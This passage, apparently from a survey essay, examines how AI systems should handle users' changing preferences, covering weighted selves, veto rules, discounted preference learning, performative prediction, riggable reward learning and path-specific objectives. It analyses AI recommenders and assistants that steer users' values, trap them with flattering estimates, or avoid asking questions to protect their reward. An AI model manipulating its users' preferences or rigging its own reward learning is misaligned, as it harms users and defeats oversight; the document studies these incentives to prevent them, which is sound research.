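If no single version of a person has the final say, a designer could try to give each version some influence. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes this approach, and suggests treating a person whose values may change as a collective of selves with different values. When Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt a child, for example, the values Pettigrew had at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while the values of a future parent might favour having adopted.

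Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects several simpler answers and proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. For Bob, we could give the believer a weight w and ordinary Bob a weight 1 − w. Showing conspiracy theories is then worth 100w − 100(1 − w) per step, and doing nothing is worth −100w + 10(1 − w). Showing them is worth more if w exceeds about 0.35, so Bob can end up a believer even when ordinary Bob has nearly twice the believer's weight.

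The averaging needs ratings on a common scale, so the problem of the generous marker returns. It also needs weights, and Carroll and colleagues point out that plans may become inconsistent if a person reconsiders the weights at each decision. Suppose Bob always gives 80% of the weight to whichever self he currently is. Ordinary Bob decides to avoid conspiracy theories, but if he accidentally becomes a believer, he decides to keep seeing them. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and values can be separated, since ordinary Bob's low rating of conspiracy theories may already include his opinion of the person he would become.

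These difficulties may be tolerable when a person chooses for themselves. Pettigrew had to make the choice anyway and would live with the result. An assistant that picks the weights for a user has much more room to favor ones that suit whoever built it.

### A veto for every possible self

One way to avoid weights is to act only when all the selves agree. The idea has a precedent in the debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. One test treats a nudge as legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Final reward has the same flaw as this test. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, Pettigrew's alternative requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

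Unambiguous improvement extends this to long series of actions. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. The rule never compares one version's scores with another's, so a version that scores everything highly has no extra influence.

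It protects Bob completely, since ordinary Bob rates any display of conspiracy theories below inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing and make alignment trivial. Inaction does pass by definition, but the rule doesn't always choose it. In another of Carroll's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who wants to cook and the Taylor who wants to teach disagree about which career is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, as Taylor does now. The rule therefore lets the assistant encourage either career.

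The rule permits action less often when the versions of a person disagree more, and it counts every version that *some* policy could produce. Suppose an online tutor could, by teaching badly enough, turn a student into someone who hates mathematics and would rather have no lessons. Under the rule, that hypothetical student can veto the real student's lessons. A system with more ways of changing people faces more vetoes, so the rule restricts a powerful system most, even if it would only ever have used its power well.

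Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is too cautious for many purposes. If it permits only inaction, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. This suggestion is reasonable for a feed that spreads conspiracy theories, but less so for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people.

### What counts as doing nothing

The veto and the definition of influence both compare the system with inaction, which isn't always easy to define. For a social media feed, researchers have used baselines such as a chronological feed, random posts, another company's recommender and no platform at all. Each gives a different estimate of the system's influence. As the experiment on X suggested, switching an algorithm off may not restore the baseline, because users keep following the accounts it led them to.

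Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human one. They limit how far the system can move people's preferences from that baseline. At each step, a designer measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. One limit applies to each step's distance and another to the total.

Measuring influence by expected preferences can miss large effects on individual users. For example, consider the listeners whose taste for two radio stations works like an urn with one ball for each. Suppose a recommender tosses a coin for each new user and plays either station A or station B ten times in a row. Those who hear A end up with an expected lifetime share of 11/12 for A, and those who hear B with 1/12. Averaged over the coin toss, the expected share is still 1/2, the same as without the recommender,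 so the measured influence is zero even though the recommender has strongly influenced every user. Carroll's definition would count this as influence because it compares all the probabilities, not only the average.

A neutral baseline isn't necessarily a good one either. Someone left alone may sink further into an addiction, and a system that must let their preferences change as they would without intervention can't help. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate in such cases, and that deciding which changes are improvements requires a further value judgment.

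### Which changes are legitimate

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a second story that uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she rates at −100 when tired and 100 once energised, or it can do nothing. The two problems are mathematically identical, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. If they are right, no formula that uses only the ratings and the rules for how preferences change can give the correct answer in both cases.

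The missing information may be how the change happens. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. Legitimacy depends on the process, not the resulting values. Two people may both come to love jazz, one by exploring it freely and the other through manipulation, and only the second change is objectionable. Ammann proposes judging legitimacy by how far the person determines the change themselves.

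By this standard, Diana's nudges could be legitimate if she had signed up for them and could easily turn them off, and so could Bob's conversion if he had gone looking for the theories and weighed the evidence himself. The standard therefore distinguishes cases by facts that the ratings leave out.

Alice's case is harder. She freely asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, and she freely changed her mind. The assistant should refuse her if self-determination includes the right to bind one's future self, but order the burger if it includes the right to break free. The criterion explains why it is wrong to soothe away her worries to raise her satisfaction, but not which of her two instructions to follow.

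Researchers have begun to apply similar distinctions to data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, classifies conversations partly by whether the AI distorts the user's value judgments. Distortion means changing those judgments in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". Nobody seems to know how to measure authentic values, but the definition also covers cases in which a user adopts the AI's confident moral verdict without thinking critically about it, and an observer can look for signs of that in a conversation.

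*Moral Change or Noise?* discusses what to do when people's moral choices change over a series of questions. Such a change can be a reason to trust either the early answers or the later ones. Some people may start with careful reasoning and simplify it as they go on, so a system might do better to learn from the choices for which they considered all the information. Others may not have settled views yet, so the researcher should keep asking and learn from the later answers.

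One of Kanwal and Tran's other proposed constraints would forbid a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape their preferences. This would rule out converting Bob with false theories, provided somebody could reliably judge what is false. It would not protect a user whose tastes a feed had narrowed without giving them false information. Kanwal and Tran also propose that people should endorse the whole history from their final standpoint, but a contented believer would do so. The constraints therefore have to be applied together, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of them and how strict to make them.

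Ammann's argument has a second half, which is that AI systems could do harm by *preventing* legitimate changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model one way this could happen. Each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of the user's values, and the user's own values are partly drawn towards that estimate. Meanwhile, conditions in society change, and people slowly learn which values suit them. Without social influence and random variation, the rules are

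assistant's estimate: M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

user's values: V(t+1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t))

Here E is the set of values that best suits current conditions, w is how fast people learn from experience, λ is how fast the assistant updates, and α is how strongly it pulls on the user. If E moves steadily by v per step, the user's values settle at a constant distance behind it:

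gap = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant trails by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 increases this lag fivefold, to 0.5. The user is unlikely to notice, because the assistant's estimate is only 0.2 behind the user's own values, and people in the model use an assistant more if it seems to share their values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

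The model assumes that some set of values suits each period best, and that people benefit from drifting towards it. The team acknowledges that resisting a social change can be a moral duty, and in a society that was growing crueller, the user with the slow assistant would be better off. The model shows that an assistant can hold back both legitimate and illegitimate changes just by being faithful to its user's past views, but it doesn't show which changes are legitimate.

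Faster updating shrinks the gap. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the user's lag from 0.5 to 0.14. Updating quickly does little harm in this model because the assistant only pulls people towards their own past. An assistant that could also push people towards new preferences, as Bob's feed does, would quickly accept the preferences it had created if it followed the same rule.

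## Methods that track changing preferences or avoid steering them

An assistant that updates slowly can keep acting on preferences its user no longer has, while one that updates quickly may accept preferences that it created. Researchers have mostly tackled these problems separately. Some design learners that track changing preferences, usually assuming that the changes would have happened without the system. Others try to remove a system's incentives to change people. Doing both is hard because a system tracks preferences through new feedback, which it may have influenced.

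### Giving old comparisons less weight

The simplest response to drift is to discount old data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation to do this. Each comparison needs a date, and its weight shrinks by a fixed fraction with every time step since then. If the weight falls by 5% per step, a comparison made 14 steps before the latest counts about half as much as the latest, and a comparison made 50 steps before counts about 8% as much.

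In the earlier example, people chose A over B with probability 0.9 in the first half of the data and 0.1 in the second, so a pooled reward model scores A and B equally. If each half lasts 50 steps, the 5% discount gives the first half only 7% of the total weight, and the weighted share of choices for A is 16%. The fitted reward difference is then about −1.7, fairly close to the correct −2.2.

If tastes are fixed, the discount wastes data. After ten years of one comparison a day, the system would have about 3,650 comparisons, but its estimate would be only as precise as one from 39 equally weighted comparisons.

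Son and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, using simulated drift. In one dataset, the preferred answers to questions about global issues moved over 100 steps from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the standard method. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped, so a model given the date won't necessarily learn to use it.

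In other datasets, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's judgments to another's. The gap between the methods reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Without drift, the two methods did equally well.

These results show that discounting can work when the latest preferences are the right target and the data has reliable dates. But none of the drift came from real people changing their minds, and in some tests the team used the known date of the switch to set the discount. Their theoretical guarantee also requires a known limit on the total change in preferences. For a given limit, the shortfall in reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

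The trained model also stays fixed after its release, so, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, future users will interact with a model aligned to past preferences. Discounting adapts to a change in preferences whatever its cause. If a company replaces its contractors, the model learns the new contractors' preferences. When the system itself has changed its users, discounting gradually removes the influence of what they wanted before.

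### How fast a learner can follow

Duelling bandits are a simple setting for studying how well any learner can track changing preferences. In each round, the system shows a person two options and learns which one they prefer. Its regret for the round is zero if it shows the best option twice. If the best option has a 0.9 chance of beating each of the two options shown, the regret is 0.4, the amount by which 0.9 exceeds an even chance of 0.5.

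Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the preferences change from round to round. They measure the total change, V, by taking the largest change in any pairwise probability in each round and adding these up. A reversal from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.8, so V = 10 corresponds to about a dozen such reversals. Over T rounds, their algorithm's total regret is of order

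V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

This bound omits constants, logarithms and a factor that grows with the number of options. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in general. With T = 10,000 and V = 10, the bound is about 1,000, or 0.1 per round. With fixed preferences, the regret would be of order √T, which is 100.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose a learner discards its data and starts again every L rounds. Noise adds about √L of regret in each block, or T/√L in total, while changes within the blocks add at most about V × L in total. Longer blocks reduce the first amount and increase the second. The two are equal when L = (T/V)^(2/3), which is 100 rounds in this example, and each is then 1,000. Saha and Gupta's algorithm keeps giving every option a small share of the total weight instead of restarting, so an option that used to lose can recover quickly.

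Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on regret per round of (V/T)^(1/3), which depends only on the average speed of change, V/T. Halving it requires preferences to change eight times more slowly. If V grows as fast as T, the bound per round never falls. At V = T/10, it is 0.46, close to the maximum possible regret of 0.5.

Tracking is easier when preferences change rarely and abruptly. With 12 reversals, there are 13 periods of constant preferences, and the bound becomes √(13 × 10,000), or about 360. But this bound holds only if the designer knows the number of periods in advance. Otherwise, Saha and Gupta's bound for the same algorithm is 13 × √10,000, or 1,300.

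The rate also depends on what counts as the best option. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) gives a lower bound of order V^(1/4) × T^(3/4) for a weighted form of the Borda count, the kind of rule that pooled reward models follow. In the first example, this bound is about 1,800.

All these bounds compare the learner's choices with what the person liked best *at the time*. If a system turned Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories and then showed him only conspiracy theories, its regret from then on would be close to zero.

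### Retraining on data that the system has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when a system acts on a model and so changes the data people produce, which is then used for retraining. Each retraining fits a new model to the data people produced under the previous one. A model is stable if retraining on the data produced under it returns the same model.

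Suppose a news app estimates how many political stories a day its users want, and shows them that many. Without the app, they would want two. Each story they see raises the number they want by ε, so when the app shows θ stories, they want 2 + εθ. The app makes its first estimate from people it hasn't yet influenced, and each later one by retraining.

| Strength of response, ε | First five estimates | Where retraining leads |
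|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.88 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 2, 3.8, 5.4, 6.9, 8.2 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 2, 4.4, 7.3, 10.7, 14.9 | Grows without limit |

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by ε, so the estimates settle only if ε is below 1. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues generalises this rule. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

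Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss (the average penalty for errors) curves upwards around the best fit, and β limits how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of the loss. For squared errors, γ/β is 1, as in the news app.

Retraining can fail to converge if people's preferences respond abruptly to the model's predictions. Suppose people want something only when the model predicts that they won't. If the model predicts 1 (they will want it), the outcome is 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. The outcome then becomes 1, and the predictions keep alternating with each retraining.

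Convergence is weak evidence that the system has served people well. In the first row of the table, the app settles on four stories and its predictions are exactly right, so it passes the accuracy test. But its users want twice as much political news as they would have without it, and in the second row they want ten times as much. The data collected at the stable point can't reveal this, because the app has influenced everyone in it.

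A stable model can be the worst one by the system's own measure of error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the model is a single number θ. With one choice of constants, people respond with z = 0.75θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. After people respond, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Yet each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model moves towards the stable point at zero. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers, where people find their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas are reasonable elsewhere.

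They therefore propose minimising the loss *after* people have responded. For a value learner, this could be worse than retraining. Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example, applied here to music, shows why. Without a recommender, one group of listeners chooses jazz 60% of the time and another 40%. The model predicts 50% plus θ for the first group and 50% minus θ for the second, and acting on these predictions pushes each group's actual choices a further 0.3θ away from 50%.

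Retraining settles at θ = 0.14, where the model correctly predicts that the first group chooses jazz 64% of the time. Squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% for the first group but the actual figure rises to only 67.5%. The prediction is biased, but people with stronger leanings are easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the bias adds. Optimising fully for predictive accuracy therefore pushes the two groups further apart than retraining does.

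### Drift, influence and memory together

The original theory assumes that only the model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) instead lets a share α of each round's data come from an outside source that the model can't affect but that may change over time. The outside data helps retraining converge, because the condition loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β) when α is constant. If half the news app's data came from people it didn't influence, an ε of 1.2 would act like 0.6, and the estimates would settle at 5 instead of growing without limit.

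The outside source can also move the stable point. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total regret from retraining grows with the distance this point travels, so retraining works well when the source changes slowly and can fail when it fluctuates rapidly. The learner doesn't need to know which changes it caused, which is convenient for prediction but means the method can succeed without separating drift from influence.

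Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what the system did earlier, which rules out path dependence. The experiment on X suggests that this assumption can fail, since switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one. In a simple version, each round keeps 90% of the previous round's mix of data and draws 10% from people's response to the current model. An old model's influence then falls below 1% after 44 rounds. This fading memory delays the effect of a new model but doesn't let early events determine where people end up.

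In a November 2026 revision of *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Farina and Perdomo removed the restrictions on how people respond. Their result covers any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average loss on the data it received approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The models such a learner produces are stable on average, meaning that no fixed model would have done appreciably better on the same data. This holds even if the data depends arbitrarily on every model the system has used.

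The theorem is powerful because it places so few requirements on the outcome. Suppose a listener's taste for two radio stations works like the Pólya urn. One history leads the listener to choose station A 90% of the time, and another leads the same listener to choose it 10% of the time. A predictor that has learned the correct percentage is stable in both cases. Farina and Perdomo point out that stable solutions can be the worst possible ones, and leave open the question of when stable solutions also perform well.

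### When satisfied users attract similar users

A system that chooses what to show also controls which options get a fair trial. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) studies a platform where each success with an option attracts more users who like that option. Each user visits once, and the platform can't see what they like. In the simplest version, the chance that the next user likes an option is proportional to the option's past successes plus a starting value. This is an urn model in which the platform's choices influence which balls users add.

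Suppose option 1 succeeds half the time with people who like it, option 2 succeeds 30% of the time with people who like it, and both start with a value of 1. If option 2 happens to have the first five successes, the next user likes option 1 with probability 1/7 and option 2 with probability 6/7. Showing option 1 now succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 26% for option 2, so the better option looks much worse.

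The standard upper confidence bound algorithm shows the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average success so far plus a bonus for options the platform has tried less often. When tastes don't depend on the past, the bonus corrects for early bad luck. Here, each failed trial lowers the better option's estimate, while the other option's successes attract people who don't want the better one. Shah and colleagues proved that the best option has a positive probability of never succeeding, so the algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

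Trying options at random for longer before choosing one is still not good enough, because early successes can unbalance the population during the trial. Balanced exploration addresses this by always showing the option with the fewest successes so far. Once every option has reached a set number of successes, the platform commits to the one that needed the fewest attempts. Regret then grows only slightly faster than (ln T)², which is close to the best possible rate. For 30,000 users, (ln T)² is about 106. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies a related problem, modeling a population whose mix depends on how accurately a classifier serves each group.

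In Shah's model, the mix of arriving users changes, but no individual's taste does. If one person's taste changes by the same urn process, the first phase of balanced exploration is still attractive, because it stops a lucky early suggestion from determining which taste the person ends up with. The second phase is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues measure regret against a policy that always shows the most rewarding option, so that eventually nearly every arriving user prefers it. They suggest that a platform could deliberately shift its users towards the most profitable population. Applied to one person, this would mean learning which taste is the most rewarding to serve and then instilling it.

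### Learning that a system can rig

A different approach is to design the learning process so that the system gains nothing by influencing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn. It calls the process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the system's actions can only reveal those facts.

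Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 points by a banker's standards, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point by a doctor's. If the parents agree on a career but the child doesn't know which, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. A child who maximises points asks the mother, even if doing so loses a point by both standards, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor.

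Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a case in which both parents would say doctor and the learning program already had that information. Its reward function changed only when it asked, so the best policy was never to ask. It gave each career half the weight and pursued the banker's money, for a nominal score of 4.9. On the reward function for becoming a doctor, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. An AI assistant that expects its user's answer to lower its score has the same reason not to ask.

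Their remedy uses a counterfactual. If an instruction tells a system to maximise whatever reward function someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour, the system can write one itself. Doing so gains it nothing if the instruction refers to what the person *would have* written if the system had never been switched on. In the simulation, the corrected program's goal was whatever the mother would say, because its default policy was to ask her. It already had the information that she would say doctor, so it acted on that answer without asking anyone and scored the full 0.9.

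This works well if the person already has an answer, or would reach the same one along any normal path. Neither is true of a self-reinforcing taste, because before a listener has heard either station, nothing about them determines which one they will come to prefer. The urn gives only a range of ways the listener's life could go without the system, and a system that served the average of those lives would treat the listener as indifferent between A and B.

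The problem gets worse the longer an AI has influenced someone. A fifteen-year-old who has had an AI tutor since age five may want to study physics. What they would have wanted without the tutor depends on ten years of lessons and friendships that never happened. Even a correct answer might describe a different person, whose wishes the actual teenager has no reason to accept.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designers must settle much in advance. But people whose preferences drift need to be able to correct the system as it runs. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian for reasons unrelated to their assistant wants the assistant to learn about the change. The counterfactual method can allow for it only by correctly predicting that the person would have become a vegetarian anyway.

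### Ignoring effects that pass through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, allow a system to respond to people's present preferences while removing its reason to change them. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state it should be in. The system maximises only the reward from effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To do this, it calculates the later rewards of each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action.

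In their illustration, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the robot calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

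The method also protects Bob while he has his ordinary outlook. Showing him a conspiracy theory loses 100 points now, and the system can't count the points he would award later as a believer, because it evaluates later steps as if it had done nothing. But if a friend converts him, he gives the theories 100 points, so the system shows him one. This keeps him a believer for the next step, when the same calculation applies. The system therefore keeps him a believer indefinitely as a side effect, even though it has no incentive to do so.

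Farquhar and colleagues recognise this limit. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested the path-specific objective in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The objective slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat. Path-dependent tastes are likely to be unstable in this sense, because an accidental change can last.

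The method also needs an estimate of how preferences would have developed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how preferences normally change, or holding them at their current value. The last option is the easiest, but it ignores natural drift. The other two require a causal model of the user, and experiments alone generally can't establish path-specific effects that unfold over several steps.

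For the two radio stations, the right baseline depends on whether tastes are inborn or self-reinforcing. If a recommender has played station A to a new listener ten times, an inborn taste is the same as it would have been without the recommender, but a self-reinforcing one has moved strongly towards A. We can't tell from the listener's later choices which kind of taste it is.

A company could estimate the recommender's average influence by keeping a randomly chosen control group off it. But this gives an ensemble average, and the method requires an estimate of how one person's tastes would have developed without the recommender. If tastes develop like the urn, members of the control group end up with very different tastes, and the experiment can't show which of these a particular listener would have had.

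## Whether stable preferences lie beneath the changing ones

Methods that track preferences and methods that avoid steering them both assume that preferences really change. Some economists and philosophers reply that the change is only on the surface. If they are right, a value learner could aim at whatever stays fixed underneath. Their reply has four steps:

1. People choose differently at different times.
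2. A different choice can come from new circumstances, knowledge or skills, while the person's basic aims stay the same.
3. Some such aim, or some standard for judging preferences, does stay the same.
4. A system can find out what it is and act on it.

The first two steps are easy to accept. In the gambling experiments, for example, a single growth-seeking aim could explain both bold and cautious choices. The other two steps are disputed.

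### Habits as accumulated skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their theory, people combine goods with time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music, and their skill depends on what they did before.

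Suppose a beginner's first evening of opera gives 1 unit of enjoyment, and each further evening gives half a unit more than the last. An evening of pop always gives 3. Opera is less enjoyable than pop for the first four evenings and equally enjoyable on the fifth. After nine evenings, each has given a total of 27 units, so anyone who plans to go more than nine times will get more enjoyment from opera. An observer would say that the listener had acquired a taste for opera, while Stigler and Becker would say that the listener wanted musical enjoyment all along and became better at getting it from opera.

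In harmful addictions, by contrast, past use makes the good less effective. If tolerance halves the effect of heroin, a user who once took 10 doses for 10 units of euphoria might now take 16 doses for 8 units. The user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, but values euphoria as much as before. Stigler and Becker argue that this happens when people's demand for euphoria responds little to its cost.

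They explain other habits by the time and effort needed to gather information and learn new skills. On this account, older people change less when the world changes because they have more invested in the old ways and fewer years to benefit from new ones. This is plausible for a language or a profession, but less convincing for the migrants who kept favouring their home state's grocery brands for decades, since comparing two brands of coffee takes only a few minutes.

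The theory treats advertising as a source of beliefs, true or false, about what a product will do for the buyer. A feed that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist might likewise have changed only his beliefs about how to get what he always wanted. If so, a system could serve him by correcting those beliefs.

Stigler and Becker say their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Behaviour alone, including purchases, doesn't show whether preferences have changed. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which a person whose tastes change makes the same consumption plan as someone whose tastes don't.

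### Putting the past into the state

A value learner can copy Stigler and Becker's approach by adding past consumption to its description of the state. For example, in a cooking game described by Carroll and colleagues, a person makes soup with a robot's help and can either load onions into the pot or carry plates. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures the person's taste for onion work. Loading an onion is worth θ points to them and carrying a plate is worth 1 − θ, on top of the game's own score. Doing either task makes the person enjoy it more. Loading an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and carrying a plate moves it halfway to 0.

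Leave the game's score aside, and suppose two cooks start at θ = 0 and receive instructions for their first three tasks.

| Order of tasks | θ after each task | Task the cook then prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Onion, onion, plate | 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 | Plates |
| Plate, onion, onion | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | Onions |

Both cooks have loaded two onions and carried one plate. If each now does whichever task they prefer, the first keeps carrying plates and their θ falls towards 0, while the second keeps loading onions and their θ rises towards 1. So the order of three early tasks determines their long-run preferences.

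An observer who records only what is in the kitchen sees two cooks make opposite choices in the same situation. If the observer adds θ to the state, one rule describes both cooks at all times. They load onions when θ is above 0.5 and carry plates when it is below. The rule is stationary even though the behaviour is path-dependent. Knowing the rule would help value learning considerably, because a system could predict how a cook's tastes would develop and wouldn't average together choices made in different states.

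Even a perfect understanding of θ would not determine what the system should do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who loves onion work can enjoy three tasks per soup, while one who loves plates can enjoy only one. If the cook starts out loving plates, a robot that maximises the cook's enjoyment at each moment has a reason to block the plates until the cook takes up onions and learns to like them. A robot that maximises enjoyment by the cook's *initial* standard has a reason to block the onions, so that the cook never comes to like them.

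As in Bob's case, enlarging the state does not settle whose evaluation counts, and even the value of a single task is ambiguous. When a cook at θ = 0 loads a first onion, θ rises to 0.5, so the task is worth nothing by the cook's earlier standard and half a point by the later one.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that a designer can express any objective, including one that favours manipulation, as one fixed reward function by including the whole history in the state and giving a single reward at the end. The existence of such a function is therefore not evidence that the person had stable preferences.

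Stigler and Becker could answer that the person's unchanging utility function settles the matter, because the trained opera listener gets more of what the beginner wanted. But this answer works only if a unit of enjoyment means the same thing before and after the training, which raises the same difficulty as comparing Bob's ratings. Their theory also implies that someone who takes heroin after correctly foreseeing the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented it. Nor does it easily explain why Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, since a person with stable tastes and good foresight would not need to restrict their future choices.

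There is also a practical problem. A listener who chooses between two radio stations every week has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories after 20 weeks but lives through only one, so a system can't learn a separate response to each. Summarising the past in one number, as θ does, makes learning feasible, but only if the designer has found the right summary. Carroll and colleagues suggest pooling data from many people to learn how evaluations change, but this again assumes that different people change by the same rules.

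### Improvements that never run in a circle

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, accepts that preferences change and looks for order in how they change. If circumstances shape preferences, then judging circumstances by preferences is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Preferences could still be a useful measure for someone who knew how they varied with circumstances.

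Von Weizsäcker proposes the rule that people are biased towards their present condition. Preferences are adaptive if anyone who is used to one way of living but prefers another would still prefer the second once they were used to it. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there.

There is some evidence for this bias. When experimenters give coffee mugs to half the students in a class, the owners typically ask much more for a mug than the others will pay. In the free-choice experiments, people also come to like an item more after choosing it.

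The rule matters because it can stop a series of improvements from leading back to its starting point. In the simplest version of the argument, every way of living is worth most to someone used to it. Suppose Berlin is worth 50 to a person used to living there. Paris looks worth 55, so the person moves, and after a few years Paris is worth 65. Any further move must be to somewhere that looks worth more than 65. Berlin can never be worth more than 50, so no series of improvements leads back to it.

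A person who always prefers what they lack has no such protection. In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, von Weizsäcker (2012) imagines someone selling their piano for €500. Without the piano, the seller comes to value it at €700 and buys it back at that price. Somebody then gives the seller €200. Each of the three steps was an improvement by the seller's standards at the time, yet the seller ends up where they began. An assistant that granted every such wish would keep acting without achieving anything. The reluctant poet is similar, since he wants the life of a poet only while he doesn't have it.

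von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states the general result: series of improvements are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. This holds only under further assumptions, as an example with three cities shows.

| City the person is used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris, Berlin, Rome |
| Paris | Rome, Paris, Berlin |
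| Rome | Berlin, Rome, Paris |

These preferences are adaptive, because whenever the person prefers another city to their own, they still prefer it after moving there. But the person moves from Berlin to Paris, then to Rome, then back to Berlin. To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker assumes, among other things, that preferences vary continuously over amounts of goods and that more of a good is always better. These assumptions are more plausible for groceries than for cities, careers or religions.

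Earlier economists had asked when changing tastes lead to well-defined long-run choices. Peter Hammond treated this question very generally in *Endogenous tastes and stable long-run choice* (1976). His central condition is that choice is acyclic, meaning that while prices and income stay the same, a person never returns to an option they have rejected. With ten options, such a person can switch at most nine times before settling. Day (1986), in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, remarks that economists could safely leave the effects of experience to psychologists if tastes settled quickly enough and the settled choices looked like those of someone with a fixed utility function.

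But people can settle in different places. Left to themselves, the two cooks settle on different tasks, and neither ever goes back. Preferences can therefore be adaptive and free of circles while remaining completely path-dependent.

Von Weizsäcker proves that a fixed ranking V lies behind a person's changing preferences if their long-run choices do not depend on where they started and no series of improvements leads back to its starting point. V ranks y above x exactly when some series of steps leads from x to y and the person approves of each step when taking it. For choices between two goods, von Weizsäcker reports that a similar ranking exists even if there are several possible long-run outcomes. One outcome can then be better than another even though, from the worse one, every small change the person can afford looks like a change for the worse. The person might have to borrow money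 to reach the better one. Von Weizsäcker suggests that national health systems may be such a case, because the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own.

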